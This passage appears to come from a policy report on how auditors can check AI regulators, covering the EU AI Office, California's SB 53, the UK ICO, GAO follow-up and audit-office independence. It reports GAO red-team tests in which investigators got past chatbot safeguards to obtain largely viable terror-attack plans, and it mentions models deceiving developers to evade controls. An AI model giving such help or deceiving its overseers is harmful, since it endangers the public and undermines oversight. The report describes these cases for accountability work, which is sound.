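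A small staff also has to choose which risks to work on. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control just because they make headlines. Virkkunen has said the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity, so an emphasis on hacking may be deliberate. The auditor can count the staff time spent on each risk and ask for the document that explains the split.

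### How cases end

Most of the August requests will probably end without a formal decision. After a year, the auditor could sort them by outcome: the developer showed that it complied, the developer changed something, the Office ran out of time, or officials escalated the case. For each closed case, the file should name the evidence and the official who decided to close it. Suppose the Office had closed 25 of 30 cases and its files gave a reason for 20. The auditor would read all 25 and might find that in three of the 20, the only reason was that the company had replied. The auditor would then count those three with the five that have no reason, because a company's reply can be wrong.

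Complaints from outsiders can provide a check on these decisions. According to Mondaq, businesses that build on a general-purpose model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If the Office closed a case against a developer while a customer's complaint about the same fault was unanswered, the auditor would want to know whether the official who closed the case had seen the complaint.

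### California's record

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to produce documents by set deadlines, so an auditor can count the ones that are missing. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use of their models every three months, unless they agree another reasonable schedule with the office.

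If eight developers qualified as large and all reported quarterly, the office should have 32 summaries for 2026. Officials need no technical skill to notice a missing one. The auditor could check the public documents similarly, by listing every new frontier model and comparing its release date with the date of its required report. Unlike New York City's list of employers, this list would be nearly complete, since companies rarely release a frontier model without announcing it.

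In addition to the state's yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer still fit. If models become dangerous with less computing power, that advice will determine whether the developers examined are still the ones that matter.

Incident reports are harder to judge, because the statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to the state. An auditor who found no report would have to settle that legal question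 before criticising anyone.

In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models. They also list choices the state faces early on, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. An auditor could ask for a dated decision on each of these choices. If officials have never decided how to sort incident reports, for example, nobody can judge whether they sorted one correctly.

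The report advises the people implementing the law and does not audit them. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has since joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but an audit office looking for outside specialists would have to check for them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. That allegation doesn't establish that the suit is an enforcement action under SB 53, which would make it the first. The statute contains no general duty to have adequate safeguards. It penalizes failing to publish or send required documents, making false statements, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. An allegation of foreseeable harm seems closer to negligence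 or another general claim, though the state could also argue that OpenAI departed from its framework. An auditor should read the individual claims in the complaint and count the suit as SB 53 enforcement only if at least one relies on that law.

The suit also shows why comparing regulators by their formal actions is risky. California sued OpenAI within about four months of the attack, ten days after the AI Office sent the company questions. The state's lawyers may have been able to use ordinary law that already covered the harm, while the AI Office's powers were three months old.

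### A regulator's account of its own work

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, published the results of its supervision of the largest model developers in the country on 8 October 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026), ten developers had made changes or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

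The changes include clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights over their data, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their promises. The ICO's work concerned personal data, so the results are not evidence about catastrophic risk, but its approach resembles the AI Office's in that both deal with a handful of companies and rely more on persuasion than punishment.

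The ICO says it got results from all ten companies, but there were originally eleven. It paused its engagement with the eleventh, X.AI, after opening a formal investigation, still under way, into the company's Grok system. Pausing was reasonable, since informal talks could interfere with an investigation, but it removed the company with the most serious suspected problem from the total, so the ICO's reported result is ten of ten instead of ten of eleven.

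An outside auditor would first separate the changes companies had made from those they had only promised. The auditor would then check which changes each company had already been planning, because a developer that was already rewriting its privacy notice would have little reason to contradict a regulator that took the credit. Drafts and emails from before the ICO's first contact could show those plans.

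The auditor could also test the changes directly. Staff posing as members of the public could ask each of the ten companies for the data it holds on them, or object to its use, and record how long an answer took and whether it was correct. This would apply the New York auditors' test-call method to the companies. If four of the ten mishandled the requests after the ICO had accepted their improvements, that would be a finding about the ICO's monitoring.

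In May 2026 the ICO (2026) set out its AI work for the following 12 months, after two ministers had asked it for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". An auditor could also check the October results against that plan and the ICO's earlier strategy on AI and biometrics, looking for any task that had been dropped without announcement.

### Testing the chatbots instead of the files

All the measures so far describe what a regulator does, but auditors can also test what people can get out of the products. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office published the results of covert tests of whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan a terrorist attack. All four eventually provided usable information. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the work as the ranking member of a committee. Two agencies refused to recognise that kind of request in the DOGE audit,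 but the chatbot tests didn't require access to anyone's files.

The test was part of a performance audit that ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose four widely used American platforms. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario with mass casualties and two to an attack on the electricity grid, MeriTalk reports. GAO tested each platform once, in spring 2026, without the developers' knowledge. The published report omits the prompts and the investigators' methods, and doesn't identify which platform produced which result.

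Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but investigators got past them on each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and outside experts, and judged them largely viable. However, one plan proposed a date when the event it relied on wasn't taking place, and others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO did not test every instruction or claim that an attack would have succeeded.

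The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. The test's most important gap is that it had no second group of investigators with only a search engine, so nobody can say how much of the danger came from AI.

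GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparing platforms. Even if the four tests had been repeated trials of a single product, four successes out of four would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 47 percent. The platforms can't be compared because each faced only one of the two scenarios, once. To rank them, GAO would have needed to run both scenarios on each platform perhaps ten times, for a total of 80 tests. At up to 12 hours per test, that would take one investigator up to 24 weeks of full-time work and would still detect only large differences.

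The models have changed since. OpenAI said it replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a replay sends the same requests whatever the model answers, while a real person who is refused can try something else. Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, also described improvements. GAO could check all of these accounts without much difficulty by testing again.

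Kevin Walsh of GAO described the test as something of a departure from the office's usual reviews of government, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. No federal agency had a duty to make these companies' safeguards hold, so the result isn't a finding against any regulator. Such a test would be most useful to an auditor of a regulator if it were repeated. If the European auditors ran a similar test now and again after two years of enforcement, and the safeguards were just as easy to get around, the Commission would have to explain what its dialogues had achieved. A better result would be harder to credit to the Commission, because developers also have their own reasons to improve.

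A single test can still show something about how regulators respond. GAO knows which platform did what but has not published it. An auditor could ask whether officials in California or at the federal testing center requested those details, and what they did after getting them. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks and could ask the officials the same questions there.

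### Auditing a regulator in its first year

The AI Office's managers could reasonably object that an audit now would punish them for being new, since they weren't allowed to start investigations until August and can't have finished any. The audit would predictably find vacancies and unfinished procedures, and opponents of the law would quote those findings as proof that it doesn't work. The worst effect might be to give officials who expect an auditor to ask about fines a reason to rush out a weak case, which the company could then overturn in court.

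An audit also takes staff time, though less than people often suggest. If three of the unit's 36 people spent three months answering auditors' questions, that would use about 2 percent of the unit's annual staff time.

Later auditors will need something to compare with. If the Court of Auditors first looks at the AI Office in 2029 and finds that officials take 60 days to follow up an incident, it won't know whether that is an improvement. Some evidence, such as the date officials heard about an incident, is also lost unless they record it at the time.

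GAO's 2023 audit of federal agencies' AI duties is a fair example of a baseline. GAO has tracked each recommendation since, so anyone can see which remain undone. Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations, ten agreed, and only one besides the White House budget office disagreed outright with any of them. But most of those agencies were decades old and the duties had existed for several years, so their reaction may not be a good guide to how a new regulator would respond to an audit.

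The case for an early audit is stronger if the audit is narrow. It should record and date each of the five measures, but not judge the number of fines. It should fault the regulator only for failing to do things a new office can do from its first day, such as logging incidents, saving copies of what it reads and writing down why it closed a case. It should also report any shortage of staff, but attribute it to whoever sets the budget, which for the AI Office means the Commission, the Parliament and the member states.

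If the Court of Auditors did this in 2027, members of the Parliament could compare its independent figures with the Commission's own evaluation of the Office, due in 2028.

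## Reporting the gap and getting it closed

Auditors usually can't order a regulator to change, so they have to use their reports to persuade it or the legislature that oversees it. An audit of the EU's AI Office could measure every delay correctly and still achieve nothing if readers couldn't tell what the Office should do differently.

### The parts of a finding

US government auditing standards break a finding into four parts: the requirement, what the auditor found, the cause of any difference between them, and its effect. The recommendation should address the cause. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of how agencies buy AI, has a short example. The table shows it beside a finding about the invented Model Safety Office's hospital clearances.

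| Part | GAO on buying AI | The Model Safety Office |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | agencies should share what they learn from buying AI through an online repository | no clearance until an outside laboratory has repeated the pathogen test, unless a valid exemption applies |
| What the auditor found | four agencies were not systematically collecting such lessons | five of the eight clearances did not meet the condition |
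| Cause | their policies did not require it | the clearance form has no space for the laboratory's results, the version tested or an exemption's expiry date |
| Effect | agencies miss chances to reuse good contract terms and avoid mistakes | hospitals are using five models that the Office had no proper basis to clear |
| Recommendation | each agency should change its policy to require it | the head of the Office should change the form by 1 March, and send the four models that no laboratory has tested in their current version for testing |

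All four agencies agreed with GAO. The weakest part of GAO's finding is the effect it describes, because "missed opportunities" gives a busy official little reason to hurry.

The cause is the hardest part to establish, and if the auditor gets it wrong, the recommendation will be useless. If the Model Safety Office skipped the laboratory tests because it couldn't pay for them, a better form wouldn't get them done. GAO got its explanation from the agencies' officials and checked some of their statements against the written policies. In the hypothetical case, an auditor could also compare the three good files with the five bad ones. If the same official had signed all five bad files, the form would probably not be the main problem.

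A recommendation also has to be specific enough that people can tell whether the regulator has carried it out. "Strengthen oversight" is too vague to check. The 2023 GAO audit of agencies' AI duties named the official responsible for each recommendation but set no deadlines, so agencies proposed their own.

### The right of reply

Before publishing, auditors send the regulator a draft and ask for comments. US law normally limits this stage to 30 days for GAO reports. The regulator can correct mistakes and point out events that have made the draft out of date. In 2023, the White House budget office objected to a draft recommendation that it publish a roadmap of its AI guidance, because President Biden had since issued an order containing one. GAO kept the recommendation but updated its report to say that the order would satisfy it.

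By replying, the regulator also commits to a position. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports that when the New York State Comptroller examined state agencies' use of AI, most of them said they would consider or adopt his advice, while the motor vehicles department disputed some of the findings. Auditors normally print such objections with their own answer, so legislators can judge who has the better argument.

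In Britain, the National Audit Office and the department it is auditing agree the facts before a report is published. Members of parliament can then use a hearing to discuss what officials will do about a problem instead of whether it exists. This process also gives officials a chance to bargain over wording, so an auditor should keep a record of each change to a draft and the reason for it.

After GAO publishes recommendations to a US federal agency, the agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress what the agency has done about them. GAO lists each recommendation in a public database and keeps it open until GAO has evidence that the agency has acted or decides that the agency never will.

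### What became of GAO's 35 recommendations

The 2023 audit found that most large civilian agencies had not met all their AI requirements, and it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part and four took no position. The White House science office rejected the only recommendation it received, which was about notifying the agencies covered by the memorandum on regulating AI. The budget office accepted one recommendation and rejected another.

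According to GAO, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations by July 2025, 19 months after publication. Sixteen of the 19 agencies had carried out none.

| What GAO recommended | Recommendations | Closed by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide tasks for the White House budget and science offices and the personnel office | 6 | 3 |
| Plans for regulating AI | 4 | 1 |
| Plans to bring an agency's own AI into line with a 2020 order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
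| Corrections to inventories of AI uses | 15 | 0 |

Agreement with GAO's recommendations was a poor predictor of whether an agency would carry them out. Of the ten agencies that accepted every recommendation they received, only the Transportation Department had completed any. The budget office had completed the recommendation it rejected but not the one it accepted.

Agencies had given GAO expected completion dates for 15 of the open recommendations, the latest being 31 January 2025. Six months after that date, GAO had not closed any of the 15.

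Some agencies may have done more than the count shows, since GAO doesn't accept an agency's word. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't send GAO a copy. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs sent theirs, but GAO found required information still missing. Transportation sent one that followed the previous year's instructions. An inventory is due every year and its instructions change, so an agency can correct the faults GAO found under the old instructions and still not meet the current ones. A recommendation that asked for one complete inventory under the instructions then in force would have been easier to close.

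Transportation submitted its plan for regulating AI in April 2024, four months after GAO's report and almost three years late. GAO deserves only part of the credit, because the department had already drafted the plan during the audit.

President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 didn't cancel the open recommendations, because most were based on older texts that were still in force, but it disrupted the agencies' plans for complying. The Education Department had agreed to its recommendation only on the basis of the 2020 order as amended by Biden's. The State Department had planned to correct its inventory using guidance issued under Biden's order. Both departments still had the underlying duty but no longer had the instructions they had planned to follow.

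Four recommendations are closed, or three without the budget office's roadmap, which disappeared with Biden's order. The last recommendation was for the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled by July 2025, when the State Department absorbed what remained. A tracker should record who takes over an agency's duties when it is dismantled.

The figure of four may be out of date. In November 2026 GAO said that agencies had acted on its recommendations about AI oversight during the past year, but it didn't say how many, and it doesn't seem to have published a newer count.

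Nineteen months is also early by GAO's usual five-year measure. Across the government, agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, according to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a GAO letter to the Small Business Administration. The 2023 audit won't be five years old until December 2028. This figure is easy to confuse with the 77 percent in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* (2026), which covers its work on duplicated programmes since 2011 and includes the 5 percent that Congress and agencies had only partly addressed.

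### New York City, three years later

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, had less success with New York City's own use of AI. His 2023 audit covered the police, education and buildings departments and the children's services agency from January 2019 to November 2022, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. The city had a system for reporting its algorithmic tools but no rules for using them fairly and no way to handle complaints, according to City & State (2023). City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that its new Office of Technology and Innovation would do better.

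DiNapoli made three recommendations: adopt a unified framework for AI, find the gaps in existing policy, and introduce policies to fill them. In his follow-up, published on 27 August 2026, he rated all three "partially implemented", Smart Cities Dive reported. By April 2026 the city had developed definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun assessing the risks of some tools. It still had no complete inventory, no consistent standards across agencies and no formal process for public complaints, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The technology office had also not finished its requirements for approving tools, or its procedures for checking data quality, accuracy and bias.

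Much of what the city had done was voluntary. Some risk assessments took place only if an agency asked for one, and the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. The technology office answered that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean agencies were reporting more honestly or using more AI, and nobody can tell which without a complete inventory.

The city's own progress report had been much more positive. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) stated that the office had "initiated or completed" 30 of the 37 actions in its plan within a year. That figure counts an action that has only reached a first meeting the same as a finished policy. DiNapoli's grade of "partially implemented" is similarly vague, since it covers everything from a first draft to a nearly complete system, so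 his list of unfinished work is more informative.

Laws the City Council passed in 2025 may achieve what the audit didn't. They require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would evaluate agencies' tools and set up the missing complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said it was going ahead and that the budget included six posts for the office, but it had announced nothing more by the end of August. An auditor can now cite a legal deadline, which is stronger than the Comptroller's advice.

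### When a recommendation stalls

Auditors can raise the pressure on a slow agency in stages. GAO designates its most important recommendations as priorities and writes to the agency's head about them. In June 2026, 14 of the Small Business Administration's 60 open recommendations were priorities, and the agency had carried out three since the previous year's letter. Congress can go further by holding hearings, withholding money or turning a recommendation into law.

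In May 2026 GAO reported that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published its uses of AI, as it is required to do. U.S. Congress' *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, would likewise require the agency to carry out GAO's recommendations and to produce a plan within 45 days. Larger laws routinely include such requirements, and GAO counted more than 60 instructions to agencies in the latest annual defence act that were consistent with its work.

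The same agency also shows that a regulator can close most of its old recommendations and still not cooperate with a new, politically awkward audit. It had implemented about 96 percent of GAO's recommendations from five years earlier, far above the average, yet it gave GAO almost nothing in the DOGE audit.

Auditors can also close a recommendation too early. Suppose the Model Safety Office changes its clearance form on time. Instead of closing the recommendation that day, the auditor could wait until the Office has cleared ten more models and then read those files. Ten files are a small sample, but they would show whether officials were filling in the form. The auditor could then check again without warning a year later.

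State auditors often can't watch that closely. The New York Comptroller publishes separate follow-up reports, and a batch from October 2026 found that agencies had completed some reforms but not others, including fixes to the state's oversight of dam safety, according to *State audit follow-ups show preschool and dam safety fixes still incomplete* (2026). A single follow-up shows progress at only one point in time, and an agency that doesn't expect a second has less reason to keep making fixes.

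### Do checks from above change behaviour?

Closed recommendations don't prove that audits work, because agencies might have made the changes anyway. Researchers have better evidence from places where governments audited some public bodies earlier than others, or chose which ones to audit by lottery.

Brazil's federal audit agency began choosing municipalities by public lottery in 2003 and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Because the lottery decided which municipalities had an earlier audit, the two groups should otherwise have been alike. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent, so a municipality that would have had 50 corrupt irregularities would have 46 instead. Municipalities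 could not normally be drawn again straight away, so the effect outlasted the auditors' visit, but this average doesn't show when it wears off.

Avis and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of punishment other than losing an election. An audit raised the chance of later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, by 20 percent. The comparison with an expert regulator is weak here, because an official who overlooks an incident report has usually committed no crime, and an auditor can do little more than embarrass the agency. But officials who aren't trying to hide anything may only need to learn about a fault to fix it. New York City's consumer department, for example, had no reason to want its complaint line to lose calls.

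China's central environmental inspections look more like an audit of a regulator. In 2016 and 2017, Beijing sent teams to each province for about a month to check whether local governments were enforcing pollution rules. The teams took complaints from the public and could have officials disciplined. *Dynamic Responses of SO2 Pollution to China's Environmental Inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023) found that sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from burning coal, fell while the inspectors were there and rose again after they left.

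Some local governments tried to look good quickly by closing factories en masse during inspections, including factories that complied with the rules, until the environment ministry told them to stop. A frontier-model regulator could similarly clear its backlog of incident reports in the week before an audit. The auditor can guard against this by using dated records from several months before and after the visit, or by submitting test reports without notice. But a relapse would be much harder to see than with air pollution, because sulphur dioxide can be measured every hour and nobody has a continuous measure of how well a regulator controls the risks of frontier models.

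Neither study involved a regulator judging difficult technical evidence. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that came closer. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the extra inspections at random within that group, so officials couldn't choose which factories received them. The factories' compliance improved only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones the officials had chosen themselves, so the officials knew something about where to look.

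The experiment gives auditors a reason to be careful about recommending equal attention for every developer. Suppose an auditor finds that the AI Office spent most of its time on four developers. Equal attention would make the Office easier to audit, but might make it worse at its job if those four really were the riskiest. Before proposing a quota, the auditor should ask why the Office chose those four and test its reasons on a few neglected cases. The Gujarat officials had a record of finding the worst offenders, so the result there doesn't excuse a regulator that chooses badly.

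### Paperwork and defensive regulators

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the best-known case against the spread of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had multiplied in Britain since the 1980s, in hospitals, universities and local government as well as in business. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, because systems leave documents. An audit can fail in two ways as a result. The organisation may produce paperwork that satisfies the auditor and leaves its real work unchanged, which he called decoupling. Or the audit may reshape the work, so that staff do what is easy to verify at the expense of what is useful, which he called colonisation.

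The Energy Department's plan for regulating AI, which has "None" under every heading, may be an example of decoupling. Colonisation could do more harm to a regulator of frontier models. Testers can ask a model a fixed set of questions and record a score, or they can spend three weeks trying to break its safeguards without a script. The second method probably finds more, but it leaves a messier record with more for an auditor to criticise, so officials who had just been through a hostile audit might choose the first.

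Power argues from cases and does not estimate how often these failures happen. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) measured something close to colonisation in *Distortion by Audit*, a study of government purchasing in Chile. The national audit office used a scoring rule to decide which public bodies to audit, so the researchers could compare bodies just above and just below the cut-off. After the audits, the audited bodies held fewer competitive auctions, the method the law preferred, and bought more directly from chosen suppliers. An auction has more steps than a direct purchase, and the auditors checked each step, so officials who used auctions received more criticisms.

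Some evidence suggests that audits can also make officials defensive. Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros (2016) found in *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?* that Brazil's audits reduced corruption in local health spending, but some measures of health provision, including the number of hospital beds, got worse. Officials seem to have spent less for fear of making a mistake. Similarly, an AI regulator might delay every clearance after an auditor criticised one.

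These results are compatible with the 8 percent fall in corruption. Brazil's auditors were looking for theft and fraud, and deterring those does little damage. An auditor of an AI regulator would mostly criticise judgement calls, where deterrence can easily discourage good work along with bad. Power's criticism therefore probably applies more strongly to expert regulators than to town halls.

Records that officials need for their own work are the easiest to justify. An official who takes over a case needs to know why a colleague closed it, whether or not an auditor ever asks. A separate monthly report that only the auditor reads is much harder to justify. The number of recommendations also matters. GAO made 1,173 new ones across the federal government in a single year, and a unit of 36 people like the one at the AI Office could spend months answering even 35. Three or four recommendations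 about the most harmful failures would leave the unit time to test models.

Chile's auditors could also have avoided much of the distortion by asking the same question about auctions and direct purchases, such as whether the public paid a fair price. Auditors reviewing a regulator's tests of frontier models could similarly ask whether each test's method was likely to find a dangerous ability if the model had one.

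## What makes the check politically independent

An audit office can report a regulator's failures accurately and follow them up for years, but the government may still be able to replace its head, cut its budget or ignore it. In 2007 INTOSAI, the world body for audit offices, adopted the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (an SAI is a supreme audit institution), which sets out eight principles to protect against this. The table paraphrases them and gives one way each can fail. The principles apply to national audit offices, but they also work as a checklist for inspectors general.

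| Principle | One way it fails |
|---|---|
| A legal basis that works in practice | the government breaks the law and no court reverses it |
| An independent head with secure tenure | the government picks an ally, or fires the head |
| A broad mandate and full discretion | only the legislature can start an audit |
| Unrestricted access to information | agencies withhold their files |
| A right and duty to report | only the government sees the findings |
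| Freedom to decide what to publish and when | the office holds a report back until after an election |
| Effective follow-up | nobody in the legislature asks what happened |
| Control over its own money and staff | the finance ministry sets the audit office's budget |

The declaration acknowledges that no audit institution met all of its detailed provisions. OECD's *Safeguarding the independence of supreme audit institutions* reports that in a more recent global survey of 166 audit offices, 44 percent said they had full and timely access to the information they needed, down from 70 percent in 2017. At least 40 percent reported major interference with their budgets. In a separate World Bank index from 2021, only 22 of 118 countries fully met the standard for control over staffing.

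The survey relies on self-reporting by audit offices, a limitation that *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence* acknowledges. An office under heavy pressure may be afraid to say so, and one in a budget dispute may exaggerate. The fall since 2017 is probably more informative than any single figure.

### Choosing the head

A government that can pick a sympathetic head for its audit office has little need to interfere afterwards. US law tries to prevent this at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) by having a commission of ten members of Congress, from both parties, recommend at least three candidates to the President. The President then nominates someone, and the Senate votes. Gene Dodaro got the job in 2010 after a year-long search that included interviews with 13 applicants, and no senator objected, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

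Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a long-serving GAO official, has been acting head since. In November 2026 the White House nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of its budget office. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the committee that considered him, said the commission had never met to discuss candidates. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that the committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, on party lines. The full Senate had not voted by early December. Heckman's *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, is refusing to let the Senate confirm Ueland in a batch with other nominees.

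The White House may not have broken the law. Under the statute, the commission recommends names, but the text doesn't explicitly require the President to choose one of them. James Lankford, a Republican senator who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but wasn't sure about its spirit. Dodaro and another former head of GAO, David Walker, argue that the law does require the President to choose from the commission's list.

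Ueland would also have to audit the budget office, his old employer. GAO has repeatedly found the office's spending freezes unlawful, and the office's director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO shouldn't exist. The office also writes much of the guidance that AI audits check. Ueland told senators that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody", according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

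Ueland's last job, at the federal budget office, doesn't prove he can't be independent. Elmer Staats was deputy director of the same office before he became head of GAO in 1966, and he left 15 years later with a good reputation. But Staats had served presidents of both parties, while Ueland has spent most of his career as a Republican staffer. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees made the more practical objection that if one party regards GAO's head as partisan, it can easily dismiss even very strong evidence.

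In Britain, the Crown appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, after a vote in the House of Commons. The Prime Minister can propose a name only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who by convention is an opposition MP. This gives the opposition something close to a veto. In the United States, the opposition party has seats on a commission, but the White House was able to bypass it.

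The European Court of Auditors, the most likely outside auditor of the EU's AI Office, is weaker on this point. Each national government proposes one member, and the Council appoints the members after consulting the European Parliament, whose opinion is not binding. In 2016 the Council appointed a former Maltese minister even though Parliament had voted against him. But the members run the institution together, so no single government's nominee can control it.

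### Fixed terms and removal

The head of an audit office who can't serve a second term has less reason to please the government as the first term ends. The heads of the US and British audit offices both get a single long term. Members of the European Court of Auditors can seek another six years, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with their own governments.

| | Who chooses | Term | Who can remove | Who sets the budget |
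|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of GAO | President, with Senate approval; a commission recommends names | 15 years, once | Congress | Congress |
| Inspector general of a large US agency | President, with Senate approval | none | President, after notice to Congress | Congress, after a White House proposal |
| UK Comptroller and Auditor General | Crown, after a Commons vote | 10 years, once | Crown, if both Houses ask | House of Commons |
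| Member of the European Court of Auditors | Council, after consulting Parliament | 6 years, renewable | EU Court of Justice, at the auditors' request | Parliament and Council |

US inspectors general have the weakest protection in the table. President Trump removed several in his first term, saying little more than that he had lost confidence in them. The law already required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal. In 2022 Congress responded to the firings by also requiring detailed reasons for each removal, as Law & Crime recounts.

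On 24 January 2025, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without notifying Congress. Their two-sentence dismissal emails cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the President had broken the law but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could send Congress the notice and lawfully fire them again 30 days later. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related case, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare to argue for a final judgment. The notice was supposed to give Congress time to object, but so far the government has faced no penalty in court for failing to send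 it.

The government argued that the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to limit the President's power to dismiss inspectors general. Eric Soskin, the Transportation Department's former inspector general, filed a brief on the government's side even though Trump had fired him too. His old office had audited the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument. It held, six to three, that Congress can't protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, and it overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The reasoning probably extends to the heads of most commissions that make rules or bring cases against private parties. On the same day the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because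 of that institution's distinct history. It didn't decide whether Congress can protect lower officials appointed by agency heads, a group that includes many inspectors general of smaller agencies.

If Congress created a commission to regulate frontier models, the President could probably dismiss its members at will. An outside check would then matter more, and GAO is the federal body best placed to provide one because it belongs to the legislature. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. But in 1986 the Court held that the head of GAO may not execute laws, because Congress can remove him. A federal audit body that is protected from the President therefore probably can't also have the power to give orders.

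Congress can remove the head of GAO by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. The resolution must rest on one of a few grounds, such as neglect of duty. These rules would protect a partisan head as well as an impartial one. Bobby Kogan, a budget analyst at the Center for American Progress, notes that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they controlled Congress and the presidency, according to Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly*. They would still need one of the listed grounds, and interpreting one loosely would make the next head easier to remove.

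In Britain, the Crown can remove the Comptroller only if both Houses of Parliament ask it to, and governments usually lack a majority in the House of Lords. The June ruling doesn't affect US state auditors, because it interprets the federal Constitution's separation of powers. In Illinois, which will have the most detailed frontier law to audit, the legislature appoints an Auditor General for ten years and needs a three-fifths vote in each house to remove the Auditor General for cause.

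### Money

Audit offices should be able to ask parliament directly for the money they need, according to *What is SAI independence*, a guide from IDI, INTOSAI's development arm. Britain follows this closely. A commission of MPs, which takes advice from the Treasury but doesn't have to follow it, examines the National Audit Office's budget and presents it to the Commons. The Comptroller's salary doesn't need a yearly vote. The Office for Environmental Protection, by contrast, gets its money from the minister whose department it inspects.

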